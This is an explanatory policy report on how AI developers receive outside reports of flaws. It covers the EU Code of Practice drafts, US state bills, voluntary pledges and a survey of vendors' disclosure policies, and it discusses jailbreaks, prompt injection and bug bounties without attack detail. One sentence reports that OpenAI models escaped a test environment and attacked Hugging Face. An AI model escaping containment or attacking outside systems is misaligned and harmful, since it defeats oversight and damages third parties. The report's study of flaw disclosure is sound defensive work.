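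The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also listed performance indicators for this measure, including bug bounties with guarantees against retaliation, access within 30 days of a formal request, and a policy that let assessors publish 60 days after notifying the company. The chairs of the drafting groups said that few respondents had objected to the measure in the first draft.

Companies did object to the second. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald and colleagues, records concern about the words "non-restrictive access", which Microsoft had complained about in February. The chairs replied that access through an API, which lets researchers send requests to a model from their own software, would be enough, and that companies could set criteria for choosing researchers, with stricter ones for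 models without safeguards.

This was the decisive change for independent researchers. The second draft had not defined who counted as an external assessor after a model's release, so an uninvited researcher who followed the rules might have claimed protection from retaliation. From March onward, the promise not to retaliate covered only people a company had accepted into its research program. The recorded objections concerned access to models, and nothing in the chairs' explanation suggests that anyone opposed protecting researchers who used the public version.

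The chairs also removed the performance indicators from the whole Code. They thought several were easy to game, and some stakeholders had misread them as compulsory. This removed the target for bug bounties under this measure. Outside the cybersecurity rules, bounties remained only in a list of monitoring methods that companies should consider.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
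|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment before release | Only if the model might add new risk or the company lacked expertise | For every identified systemic risk, unless the model was similarly safe or derived from a safe one | For systemic risks, unless the model is similarly safe |
| Testers protected after release | External assessors who follow the rules | Assessors the company has chosen | Evaluators the company has chosen |
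| Usual limit on delaying publication | 60 days | 30 days | 30 business days |
| Near misses | Companies encouraged to report them | Known near misses included in incident reports | Related patterns, such as near-miss data, included in incident reports |
| Incident records kept for | 12 months | 36 months | 5 years |

All three versions let a company go ahead without outside assessors if it had looked for qualified ones and failed to find any. Otherwise, some changes made the requirements stricter and others loosened them. For instance, the third draft was stricter than the second on assessment before release, although it gave companies until November 2025 to find assessors. The final text has no such grace period.

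### From the third draft to the final text

The last round of drafting removed the words "safe harbour" but left the ban on legal and technical retaliation almost intact in the final text, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The drafters added a condition that evaluators must not use their access in ways that put public safety at significant risk. They also relaxed the condition on user data. The third draft required testers to have a user's explicit consent before deliberately accessing sensitive data, while the final text requires only that they not break EU law.

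The rules on access after release changed more. The third draft, from March, would have required companies to run a research program with free API credits for non-commercial research, and barred them from storing or analyzing what evaluators typed into the model without permission. The final text keeps the free access but drops the program, and it allows companies to analyze evaluators' results to assess and reduce systemic risk. It also exempts models about as safe as a reference model from providing this access, an exemption that in the third draft applied only to assessment before release.

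A small change to the exemption from outside assessment before release matters for flaw reports. Under the third draft, a company could not use a model as the reference for this exemption if someone had shown it to have "material safety or security flaws", so an outsider's report could have led to the company losing the exemption. Under the final text, the test is whether there are other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A serious flaw report could still meet that test, but the company has more room to decide that it doesn't.

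The drafts are fairly similar on monitoring after release. The second encouraged companies to consider anonymous reporting channels and incident forms, the third said they "shall consider" a range of methods, including these, and the final text says companies will take the listed methods into account in their monitoring. The chairs said in March that companies could choose whichever methods suited them.

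The one firm reporting channel was already in the cybersecurity rules in the second draft, from December 2024. That draft required secure channels for third parties to report security issues, and it tied this group of measures to a NIST catalog of security controls. One control it cited, RA-5(11), calls for a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities in an organization's systems. So the drafters seem to have taken the channel, and its limit to security issues, from an existing security standard.

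### The industry case

Microsoft's German subsidiary set out the main objections to the third draft in a paper that it filed in the German parliament's lobby register and sent to the federal economics ministry on April 8, 2025 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). It was the company's fourth paper on the AI Act since December.

In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft argued that the Code should encourage external assessment but not require it. This was a fair reading of the AI Act, which requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't specify who must do the testing. Recital 114, part of the act's explanatory preamble, allows internal or external testing. The Decoder had already noted in *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* that the act did not provide for the external audits proposed in the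 Code's first draft.

Microsoft argued on practical grounds that few experts could assess systemic risks in models, and that there was no settled way to tell whether an outside test was valid. It said a mandate would therefore take up staff time that companies could spend on reducing risk. The company also objected to fixed qualifications, such as a doctorate, because they might exclude capable people with other backgrounds. It suggested more flexible ways of working with outsiders, including disclosure policies and bug bounties.

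Those suggestions are closer to flaw reporting than a formal evaluation is, and would suit a freelancer like Kuszmar better. But Microsoft wanted all outside assessment to be optional, so a company would not have had to adopt any of them.

Microsoft objected to the reporting of near misses, arguing that the term was unclear, that the act covers only actual incidents, and that reporting near misses would compete for resources with the response to real incidents. The legal argument is strong, since Article 55 mentions only serious incidents. The argument about resources looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face weeks after escaping their test environment.

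### What the final text granted

Seven of Microsoft's requests bear on outside testing, incident reporting or the range of risks covered.

| Request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make outside assessment before release optional | Still required, with exemptions | Refused |
| Make it optional after release | Access still required, but with a new exemption for similarly safe models | Mostly refused |
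| Drop fixed qualifications for evaluators | A doctorate or three years' experience became "indicative", but outside evaluators still need expertise | Partly granted |
| Stop requiring particular monitoring methods | Tracking breaches of usage rules became an example, but companies must still monitor their own products | Partly granted |
| Make near-miss reporting voluntary | Near-miss data became an example of the patterns to report | Partly granted |
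| Limit reports to confirmed incidents | A reasonable suspicion of the model's involvement is enough | Refused |
| Remove harmful manipulation from the mandatory risks | Still on the list | Refused |

The near-miss result is more mixed than the table shows. The third draft asked companies to include in an incident report any known earlier near miss involving a similar incident. The final text asks for patterns that the company's monitoring has detected and that are probably connected to the incident, "such as" data on near misses. A company that has logged a series of relevant near misses would still have to mention them, but it has more say over what counts as a pattern.

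The drafters also added a definition of "near miss", which answers the complaint about clarity. A near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report even if it involved a similar model, possibly one from another developer.

### Why a match does not prove influence

Microsoft sent its paper to a German ministry nine days after the deadline for written comments on the third draft. The chairs may never have read it, but its arguments could have reached them through the company's survey response or through the German government, since member states discussed the drafts with the chairs.

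The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports around 1,000 participants. When a change matches a request, another participant might have asked for the same thing, or the drafters might have thought of it themselves.

In its paper, Microsoft wanted to remove a separate assessment of whether a developer's safety framework was adequate for a new model. The assessment was due four weeks after the developer notified the AI Office of the model. The final Code has no separate commitment on adequacy assessments, but this may not be because of Microsoft's lobbying. The chairs had already written in March that they expected to streamline the commitment further.

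A refusal doesn't prove a lack of influence either, because companies might have prevented stricter wording from ever reaching a published draft. They had regular opportunities to do so, since the chairs held workshops for model providers throughout the process. For the last round, the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society groups and for businesses that build on the models.

The chairs' explanations are better evidence of industry influence, because the chairs sometimes attributed an objection to providers and then described the change it prompted. In the second draft, for example, they reported providers' fears that outside assessment might turn into a requirement for approval before release. In response, they limited the cases in which outside assessment applied and made clear that companies could disagree with the assessors. The final text came without such explanations,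 so the reasons for the changes after March are harder to establish.

### Demands from the other side

The chairs usually summarized opposing views without naming the organizations behind them. Some respondents wanted stricter rules on outside assessment than the first draft contained, and others continued to insist that it be mandatory before release. They got much of this in March, when outside assessment became the default for every systemic risk a company had identified.

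Critics of the incident rules also won changes. In the second draft, the chairs had told companies to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, such as deaths and damage to infrastructure, and had left out breaches of fundamental rights. After complaints, they dropped the passage and restored these breaches in the third draft. Respondents also thought 12 months was too short a time to keep incident records, and the period grew in each later version. Civil society groups and smaller companies supported a reference to the EU's whistleblower directive, but the chairs moved it from the commitments to the explanatory recitals.

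Developers of open models had different interests because they cannot watch how people use a model after downloading it. In the first draft, the chairs asked how these developers could monitor their models without harming users. The second draft would have made them enforce licenses that required users to share evidence about risks whenever other methods fell short. By March this was no longer mandatory.

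Developers of open models also kept a simpler way to satisfy the access rule. Under the third draft, a developer could meet the whole measure on testing after release by fully open-sourcing the model. The final wording is a little more cautious and treats downloadable weights as one way to provide access.

### The state bills

California's lawmakers first tried a much broader definition of an incident. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to report certain events within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon, even if nobody had been hurt. These events included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, which might well have covered the nerve-agent jailbreak that SB 53 leaves out.

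In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky settings. He did not object specifically to incident reporting. SB 53 also applies only to very large models, so that objection doesn't explain why the definition of an incident became narrower. More likely, the definition narrowed because large AI companies had fought SB 1047 and its supporters needed a bill the governor would sign. The final version of SB 53 also dropped mandatory outside audits, which had been in SB 1047 and, as late as July 2025, in SB 53 itself.

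SB 1047 had no channel for the public to report incidents. In one change that helped outsiders, SB 53 created one, though only for critical safety incidents.

New York followed a similar course in less time. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including failures of controls and unauthorized use of a model. The jailbreak might have qualified under that version too. The amendments that Governor Hochul required replaced this definition with California's and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added a public channel modeled on California's.

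None of these versions protected outside researchers, so nobody removed a safe harbor during the negotiations in either state.

### Weighing the explanations

The limits of the law best explain the Code's narrow scope. Article 55 concerns systemic risks and serious incidents, and a code meant to help companies comply with it could hardly require them to accept reports of every biased image. The chairs of the safety chapter mentioned "challenging legal constraints" in their closing statement, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces. In March, they also made the publication of companies' safety frameworks and Model Reports conditional, saying this would align the Code better with the act.

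This legal explanation is hard to separate from industry pressure, because companies often made the legal argument themselves. Providers had complained that requiring them to publish Model Reports went beyond the act before the chairs changed that rule. But the chairs rejected the same argument when companies used it against outside assessment. Legal limits also don't explain why only selected evaluators are protected from retaliation, since the same promise could have covered everyone who tested the public version responsibly.

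Industry pressure explains that restriction better, though perhaps indirectly. Companies resisted open access, and the chairs let them choose who got it. Because the legal protection depended on access, independent researchers may have lost that protection as a side effect. Industry pressure also plausibly explains the narrower definitions in the state bills, but the evidence is weaker because those bills do not come with explanations like the ones the chairs gave.

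Reuse of existing rules explains much of the rest. The chairs said they had adapted the Code's incident reporting from Article 73, the act's rule for high-risk systems, which covers only serious incidents. The security channel came from cybersecurity practice, and New York took its definition from California. Copying saves time and simplifies compliance for companies subject to several sets of rules, but none of these sources was designed for flaws that have harmed nobody and involve no security breach.

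The weakest explanation for what was left out is that the proposals came too late. The Code's first draft included assurances against retaliation months before the March 2025 proposal. Two of the Code's vice-chairs, Rishi Bommasani and Markus Anderljung, were also among that proposal's 34 co-authors, and Anderljung's working group dealt with outside assessment and incident reporting, so the drafters must have known about the ideas. California's legislators received a recommendation for a safe harbor from their own experts about three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

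Timing may have mattered more for the standard flaw report and the coordination center. Longpre's group published its full plan in the same month as the third draft, when only one round of drafting remained. By then the chairs were trying to shorten and simplify the Code. But Cattell and colleagues had published a report template in 2024, early enough to be considered for any of the drafts.

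## Voluntary pledges and how signatories scored on them

Between July 2023 and May 2024, most of the leading AI developers promised governments that they would encourage outsiders to report problems in their models. The wording was loose enough that a company could keep the promise by paying for reports of ordinary security bugs in an AI product. Even so, by the end of 2024 only eight of the 16 companies that made the promise to the White House had published evidence of keeping it. The pledges probably sped up changes at a few large developers, but there is little evidence that they influenced others.

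### One promise in three documents

The White House obtained the first version of this pledge in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is the fourth of eight commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Companies would establish "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to encourage people to disclose "weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviors," or "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs." Eight more companies accepted the same terms that September in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024.

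The G7 governments followed in October 2023 with voluntary guidance, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the pledges reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organizations had signed on by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

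| | White House, 2023 | Hiroshima Code, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words | "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" | "third-party and user discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" | "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" |
| Force | Companies "commit" to it | Developers "are encouraged to consider" it | Companies "affirm their commitment" to it as a current best practice |
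| Methods named | A bounty, contest or prize, or AI in an existing bounty | Bounties, contests or prizes, as examples | None |

The Seoul and White House commitments are worded so similarly that they amount to one promise. The Seoul text condenses all eight White House commitments into a single sentence and keeps them in the same order. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) notes that the Seoul pledges built on the White House commitments and the Hiroshima Code.

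None of the three documents specifies what a report should contain, which problems count as "issues", or whether staff must reply. A company could decide for itself whether a biased image generator is an issue. The documents also provide no safe harbor, so a company could offer prizes for reports while its terms of service forbade the testing needed to write them. The Hiroshima Code adds that reporting mechanisms should, "where appropriate", be open to a diverse set of stakeholders.

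Another gap in the July 2023 pledge was that it applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, the pledge meant a company could have complied without accepting reports about any model then on the market. The September version changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

All three documents encourage companies to share information about risks with one another, and the White House and Hiroshima texts mention attempts to get around safeguards. But none of the three makes anyone responsible for passing an outsider's report to every affected developer. Measured against the yardstick, all three ignore the standard report and safe harbor, and dilute scope, the external channel and coordination.

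Kuszmar's jailbreak worked on eight services, and the companies behind all of them except DeepSeek had signed the voluntary commitments in Seoul. Ten months after the signing, he still needed CERT/CC to reach those signatories.

Seoul signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out numbered commitments on severe risks, but the sentence on outside reports is not one of them. Signatories did have to explain how, "if at all," outsiders took part in assessing risks, but a company could do that without mentioning flaw reports.

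### How the White House signatories scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) checked all 16 signatories against their pledges. Two of its four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also co-wrote the March 2025 proposal on flaw reporting, so they had a stake in the subject.

The study broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. A company earned a point if documents it had published by December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. News stories and leaks did not count. For indicators about a particular model, the team looked at the company's flagship.

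Two authors independently scored every combination of company and indicator, 480 in all. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the pledges.

The companies averaged 53% overall. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest scores.

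The average score for third-party reporting was only 34%. This commitment's two indicators were whether the company had established a bounty, contest or prize, and whether it had included AI systems in an existing bug bounty.

| Company | New bounty, contest or prize | AI in an existing bounty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, by invitation, for model safety issues | Yes, extended to jailbreaks that work very broadly | 100% |
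| Microsoft | Yes, for AI | Yes, for Copilot | 100% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, for model issues | 100% |
| Inflection | Yes, a closed pilot | No, it had no earlier bounty | 50% |
| Adobe | No | Yes, for its Firefly image generator and content labels | 50% |
| Amazon | No | Yes, for generative AI | 50% |
| Google | No | Yes, for attacks specific to generative AI | 50% |
| Meta | No | Yes, for privacy and security issues, including in its language models | 50% |
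| Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | 0% |

The 34% figure reflects 11 points out of a possible 32 (34.4%). Four companies earned the point for a new bounty, and seven earned the point for extending an old one.

But the White House text joined the two options with "or." Google did one of them and received half credit. Inflection lost a point for not extending a bounty it had never had. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies (50%) kept the promise.

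The overall average is also inflated because companies that don't generate images or audio received full marks on the commitment to label AI-made images and audio. Without that commitment, the average falls from 53% to about 47%. Outside reporting was still a weak spot, but the gap between 34% and 53% overstates the weakness.

### What the scores leave out

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have done more than its score shows. Only one of the eight commitments, on reporting what models can and cannot do, required companies to publish anything. The lack of published evidence is a serious problem in scoring a topic like protection against insider threats, which a company has good reason to keep quiet about. It matters less for bounties because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a company that wants reports has a strong incentive to advertise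 that it pays for them.

Cohere ran an invitation-only program through Bugcrowd but published too little about it to earn a point. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty meant to prevent AI-powered attacks, but the scorers denied it because the company did not specify that the bounty covered its own AI systems.

High scores need more caution. A company can score on the indicators by paying for reports of security bugs, without accepting reports of any other kind of flaw. Meta earned its point with a program for privacy and security issues, and it is unclear whether that program would accept a report that a model had invented court cases. Even a full score does not show that a program was open or broad. Anthropic's bounty for model safety issues was by invitation, which counts as diluted under the yardstick. OpenAI got full marks on its 2024 record but did not open its *Safety Bug Bounty*,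 for problems outside conventional security, until 2026.

Larkfield, the fictional developer with the well-run web form, would score zero because it doesn't pay for reports. Accepting reports of bias and jailbreaks without paying for them wouldn't change its score. It could score 50% by paying for reports of data theft from its chatbot, even if it kept its current scope.

The study also could not show what happened to a report after it arrived. The February 2024 examination of companies' channels came closer to measuring that by using test reports.

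Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges define success, suit each company's role, and require regular public reports. For flaw reports from outsiders, the definition of success would have to cover which flaws a company accepts and how soon its staff reply. Otherwise companies could report at length on bounties that exclude most AI flaws.

### What companies told the OECD

The Hiroshima Code now has regular reporting. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, launched in February 2025 after the G7 asked for a way to monitor the code, is a questionnaire that organizations answer voluntarily and publicly. It asks better questions than whether a bounty exists: whether third parties can report risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, whether these mechanisms are open to a diverse set of people, and whether the company rewards responsible disclosure.

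OpenAI's April *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists a disclosure policy, a bounty on Bugcrowd and a feedback form for models that behave in "unexpected or unwanted ways." The form is the broadest of these, and someone who had found the biased image generator could use it, but OpenAI's answer does not mention a reply or any way to follow the report. Asked whether it could receive reports from third parties, OpenAI answered yes and pointed to its description of red teaming. That description is mostly about experts and organizations OpenAI works with, though OpenAI also notes in it that good-faith security researchers may test its systems through the bounty.

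Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers nearly every question on this subject by referring to the company's website. There, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes "multiple mechanisms" through which third parties can report security vulnerabilities and "other safety issues." The first listed is a disclosure policy with a form for security vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues praised this page as a model for other companies because it shows what Anthropic has done about each pledge.

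In these answers to the OECD, neither company gives the number of reports it received, the time its staff took to respond or the share of flaws they fixed. The questionnaire has no questions about these figures. Readers would learn far more from them than from another list of reporting channels, and a company could publish totals without exposing any unfixed flaw.

The reports are also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that they varied widely, partly because the reporting tool was so unstructured. The OECD's own analysis (2025) was more positive. It found that many organizations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, but this is little evidence of how a company treats an outsider who reports a jailbreak.

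The OECD publishes the reports without checking them. A second round from October 2026 added new reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and others. Participants also include a Korean preparatory school, which has taken part twice. The list has no reports from Meta, xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, four of the companies affected by Kuszmar's jailbreak.

### Later scorecards

Nobody seems to have scored how well companies kept the Seoul pledge on outside reports, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments. Their scores do not cover seven of the original Seoul signatories, including Mistral and xAI, because those companies had never signed the White House commitments.

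The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, tracked the Seoul commitments and found in February 2025 that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met them. It graded the safety frameworks that companies had agreed to publish, not how they handled reports from outsiders. A company could have improved its grade with a better plan for severe risks without changing its reporting channel.

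The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind substantially ahead of the other companies. Anthropic had the best score in every domain, helped by its openness about risk assessment, its safety research and its corporate structure. These grades can be used to compare companies' general approach to safety, but they are too broad to measure flaw reporting.

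*Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), one of the index's evidence sheets, describes an agreement under which members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, share information on threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. This is the most concrete step toward coordination by companies that signed the pledges. If one member received a report of a jailbreak that helped people make weapons, it could warn the others.

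The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, so it would not address a shared tendency among AI models to invent court cases. It also leaves out non-member developers, and an outsider's report enters the system only if a member decides to share it.

### Whether signing changed anything

Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so there is no baseline for measuring the pledge's effect. The dates of their bug bounty programs provide a little evidence. OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, three months before the White House pledge, so the pledge cannot explain it. Google extended its bounty to generative AI in October 2023 and presented the change as part of carrying out its White House commitments. That is fairly direct evidence of an effect, although a company can credit a pledge for something it had already planned.

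All seven companies that signed in July 2023 earned at least one of the two points for third-party reporting, and they averaged 71%. Of the eight that signed in September, only Adobe earned a point, and the group averaged 6%. Those eight had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so their low scores suggest that signing did not by itself lead companies to create bounties.

Wang and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap across all the commitments, and suggested that the pledges better matched what the July companies already did. This seems the most likely explanation here too. Most of the July group were large technology companies or prominent AI laboratories that were familiar with bug bounties. Some of the September group had less reason to create one for AI. Palantir, for instance, was not known to develop frontier models. But Cohere and Stability AI did develop models, and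 they also scored zero.

The Seoul text called outside reporting a "current best practice", which suggests that it mostly asked companies to continue or copy what some already did. It set no penalty for failing to do so. The White House pledges have none either, although they outlasted the 2023 executive order.

xAI had neither a White House pledge nor an OECD report to live up to, but it had signed in Seoul 17 months before Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply from its safety address.

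## A survey of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies

Of 264 companies that sell AI products, 36% gave outsiders no way to report even an ordinary security flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their reporting rules. Most of the few companies whose policies mentioned jailbreaks did not accept reports of them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected every policy they could find for *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, including those of many companies that never signed a pledge. They first published the study in September 2025 and revised it for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium.

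### How the survey worked

The researchers drew their sample from product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes for software buyers. They used nine AI categories, including model providers, generative AI apps, coding assistants and data science platforms. They did not rely on companies' own descriptions because many companies advertise AI that they barely use. After merging multiple entries for the same company, the researchers had 264 vendors.

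The survey's definition of an AI vendor was meant to exclude companies that merely put a chatbot on their website. But the sample includes the travel sites Tripadvisor, Priceline and Skyscanner, so the definition seems to have been applied loosely.

For each company, the researchers looked for a security.txt file (a standard way for websites to publish a contact for security reports), checked the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, searched the web, and then looked through the company's own site. They found 168 policy documents, some of them only a contact address with a few lines of text. The other 96 companies apparently had no reporting channel, although two may have shut down. The researchers may also have missed a few channels, but a tester with a flaw to report would probably have missed those too.

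The researchers sorted the 168 documents into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor, mostly by following the headings. Forty-eight vendors mentioned AI problems, and the researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 short units. Two of them independently coded a random 100 units and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The first author coded the rest alone, so about three quarters of the AI material depends on one person's judgment.

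### Who has a channel

About 40% of the vendors ran a bug bounty, and 16% had a disclosure program that did not pay. Another 21 vendors (8%) offered only an email address or similar contact, and ten vendors ran private programs for invited researchers. Both arrangements count as diluted under the yardstick.

Most of the 36% of vendors without any channel were not the companies behind well-known chatbots. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that such platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than an app on the open internet. The survey counts every vendor equally, so a small maker of analytics software affects the total as much as Google does. For general-purpose models, it is more worrying that only 48% of model providers mentioned AI problems or listed AI products in their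 scope.

Of the 264 vendors, 24% had policies that covered traditional security without mentioning AI. Another 22% had a reporting channel but wrote so little about its scope that the researchers could not tell which reports the vendors would accept.

### Which AI problems are in scope

The researchers counted each time a policy put a particular AI problem in or out of scope. They found 140 such statements, and these are the counts for eight of the problems:

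| Problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by attacking it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 |

These counts cover only vendors that address the problem. The 27% in the jailbreak row means that three of the 11 vendors with a stated position accept jailbreak reports, or about 1% of the full sample. The other eight refuse them, and the remaining vendors take no stated position. Only one policy in the sample clearly invited reports of a chatbot inventing court cases.

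Vendors mostly accept reports of problems that let one person harm another through the product. Prompt injection often qualifies because an attacker can use it to change another person's account. Jailbreaks usually don't, because the user manipulates the model in their own session and any harm to others happens outside the product. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make this distinction explicitly. It is sensible for account security but a poor guide to severity, because it excludes a jailbreak for making nerve agents along with one that makes a model swear.

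Vendors were also more likely to put a problem in scope when they defined it by the security goal at stake, such as keeping customers' data separate. They included 29 of 32 problems defined this way, compared with 40 of 58 defined as named attacks on models and 25 of 50 defined as unwanted behavior, such as harmful output. A researcher may therefore do better to report that she can read another customer's files than to report a prompt injection, even if both descriptions are accurate.

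Vendors that pay for AI reports generally pay at least as much as they do for comparable reports of traditional bugs. Of the 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same price scale as for other bugs. Nine paid more for AI problems than for most traditional bugs of comparable severity, and four paid less. No program paid more for an AI problem than its top reward for a traditional bug.

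### Three postures

Piao and colleagues divided the vendors into three groups. They called 46 vendors (17%) *proactive* because their policies clarify how to report AI problems. Priceline, for example, reviews AI reports case by case and pays for reports of flaws that someone could exploit "in a meaningful way." It is one of nine "active supporters", which give outsiders the most guidance. Three of the nine cite frameworks such as the White House commitments or the Hiroshima Code in their policies, which is modest evidence of some link between the pledges and company rules.

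"Proactive" refers to how clear a policy is, so a proactive policy can still exclude most AI flaws. The proactive group includes vendors that refuse reports about AI in their main program but direct people to an email address, a form or a button in the app. Larkfield, the fictional developer with the thumbs-down button, would probably count as proactive.

The largest group, with 115 vendors (44%), was *silent*. These companies have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies for AI. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, does not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, yet it has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Silent vendors may therefore still act on AI reports, but researchers have to guess whether a report will be welcome. Guessing is slightly easier with 49 of these vendors, because they use bounty platforms whose submission forms include categories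 for AI vulnerabilities.

The survey classed the remaining 103 vendors (39%) as *restrictive*, but only seven of them explicitly refused AI reports. Tripadvisor's policy, for example, makes attacks on its AI systems ineligible. The other 96 had no reporting channel, so calling them restrictive implies a decision about AI that many of them have probably never made.

The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refused AI reports add up to 53, but the study counts only 48 vendors that mentioned AI. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall findings.

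### Safe harbor

Some form of safe harbor appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the others. In total, about 54 companies offered one, or one in five of the whole sample.

Policies that mention AI are more complete in almost every respect. For instance, 65% of them commit to a response time, compared with 31% of the others, and 88% specify which products are in scope, compared with 49%. Companies with experienced security teams probably do all of these things, including mentioning AI, so adding a passage on AI probably did not cause the differences.

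The survey recorded only whether a policy had a safe-harbor clause, so it can't show how many clauses cover account suspensions or let the company alone judge good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a clause may not clearly apply to jailbreak testing when the same policy excludes jailbreaks from its scope. OpenAI avoided this problem in its bounty rules by extending safe harbor to research on model issues, even though the bounty did not accept reports about them.

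### Why vendors exclude AI problems

The researchers also recorded the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI problems. Most gave theirs in a phrase or two.

| Reason | Vendors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrable security impact | 8 | Asana excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact" |
| The model is behaving as expected | 7 | Skyscanner calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models" |
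| Others cannot reliably reproduce it | 5 | Meta excludes problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced" |
| The risk is low | 4 | GitHub accepts it as "a security/usability trade-off" |
| No patch is possible | 2 | OpenAI refers to issues that "cannot be fixed directly" |

The case for excluding jailbreaks is stronger than these phrases suggest. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) makes that case after Google's first year of paying for reports about generative AI. Google received more than 140 reports on its generative AI products that year, and about one in six led a product team to make changes, a rate similar to its other bounties. So Google's staff had no general difficulty handling AI reports.

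Brown and Jaycox had difficulty with jailbreaks because Google pays the first person to report each bug, and it had no clear rule for deciding whether a jailbreak with a few words changed counts as a new one. They added that a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks. If so, a company could pay for hundreds of them and still have a model that is almost as easy to jailbreak as before.

Even a careful report can be impossible to confirm, because models are retrained and closely related models may answer the same prompt differently. When Google's staff cannot reproduce a behavior, they don't know whether the reporter was wrong, they made a mistake themselves, or the behavior occurs only about once in a hundred attempts. Finding out takes time they could spend on a bug that exposes somebody's email. The DEF CON reviewers probably faced the same problem.

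One can also reasonably argue that some of these behaviors are not faults. Piao and colleagues observe that a spell-checker will correct the spelling in an abusive letter, but nobody could submit that as a bug. If a chatbot repeats dangerous information that anyone can find with a search engine, a vendor may fairly ask what fixing it would achieve.

Most of these reasons justify not paying a fixed price for every jailbreak, but they are much weaker grounds for refusing reports altogether. Brown and Jaycox themselves accept that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects." A separate channel would not have to pay the first reporter or promise a patch. Its staff could group reports by technique, ask how often an attack works, and judge severity by what the model reveals, regardless of whose session it happens in. OpenAI (2026) later required attacks that hijack a user's AI agent to work at least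 half the time to qualify for its safety bounty.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute the claim that jailbreaks necessarily take a long time to fix, because some methods let developers block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples. Where no fix exists, a company can still stop individual users or withdraw a feature when abuse becomes intolerable, but only if it knows about the problem. Piao and colleagues describe these measures as best practice.

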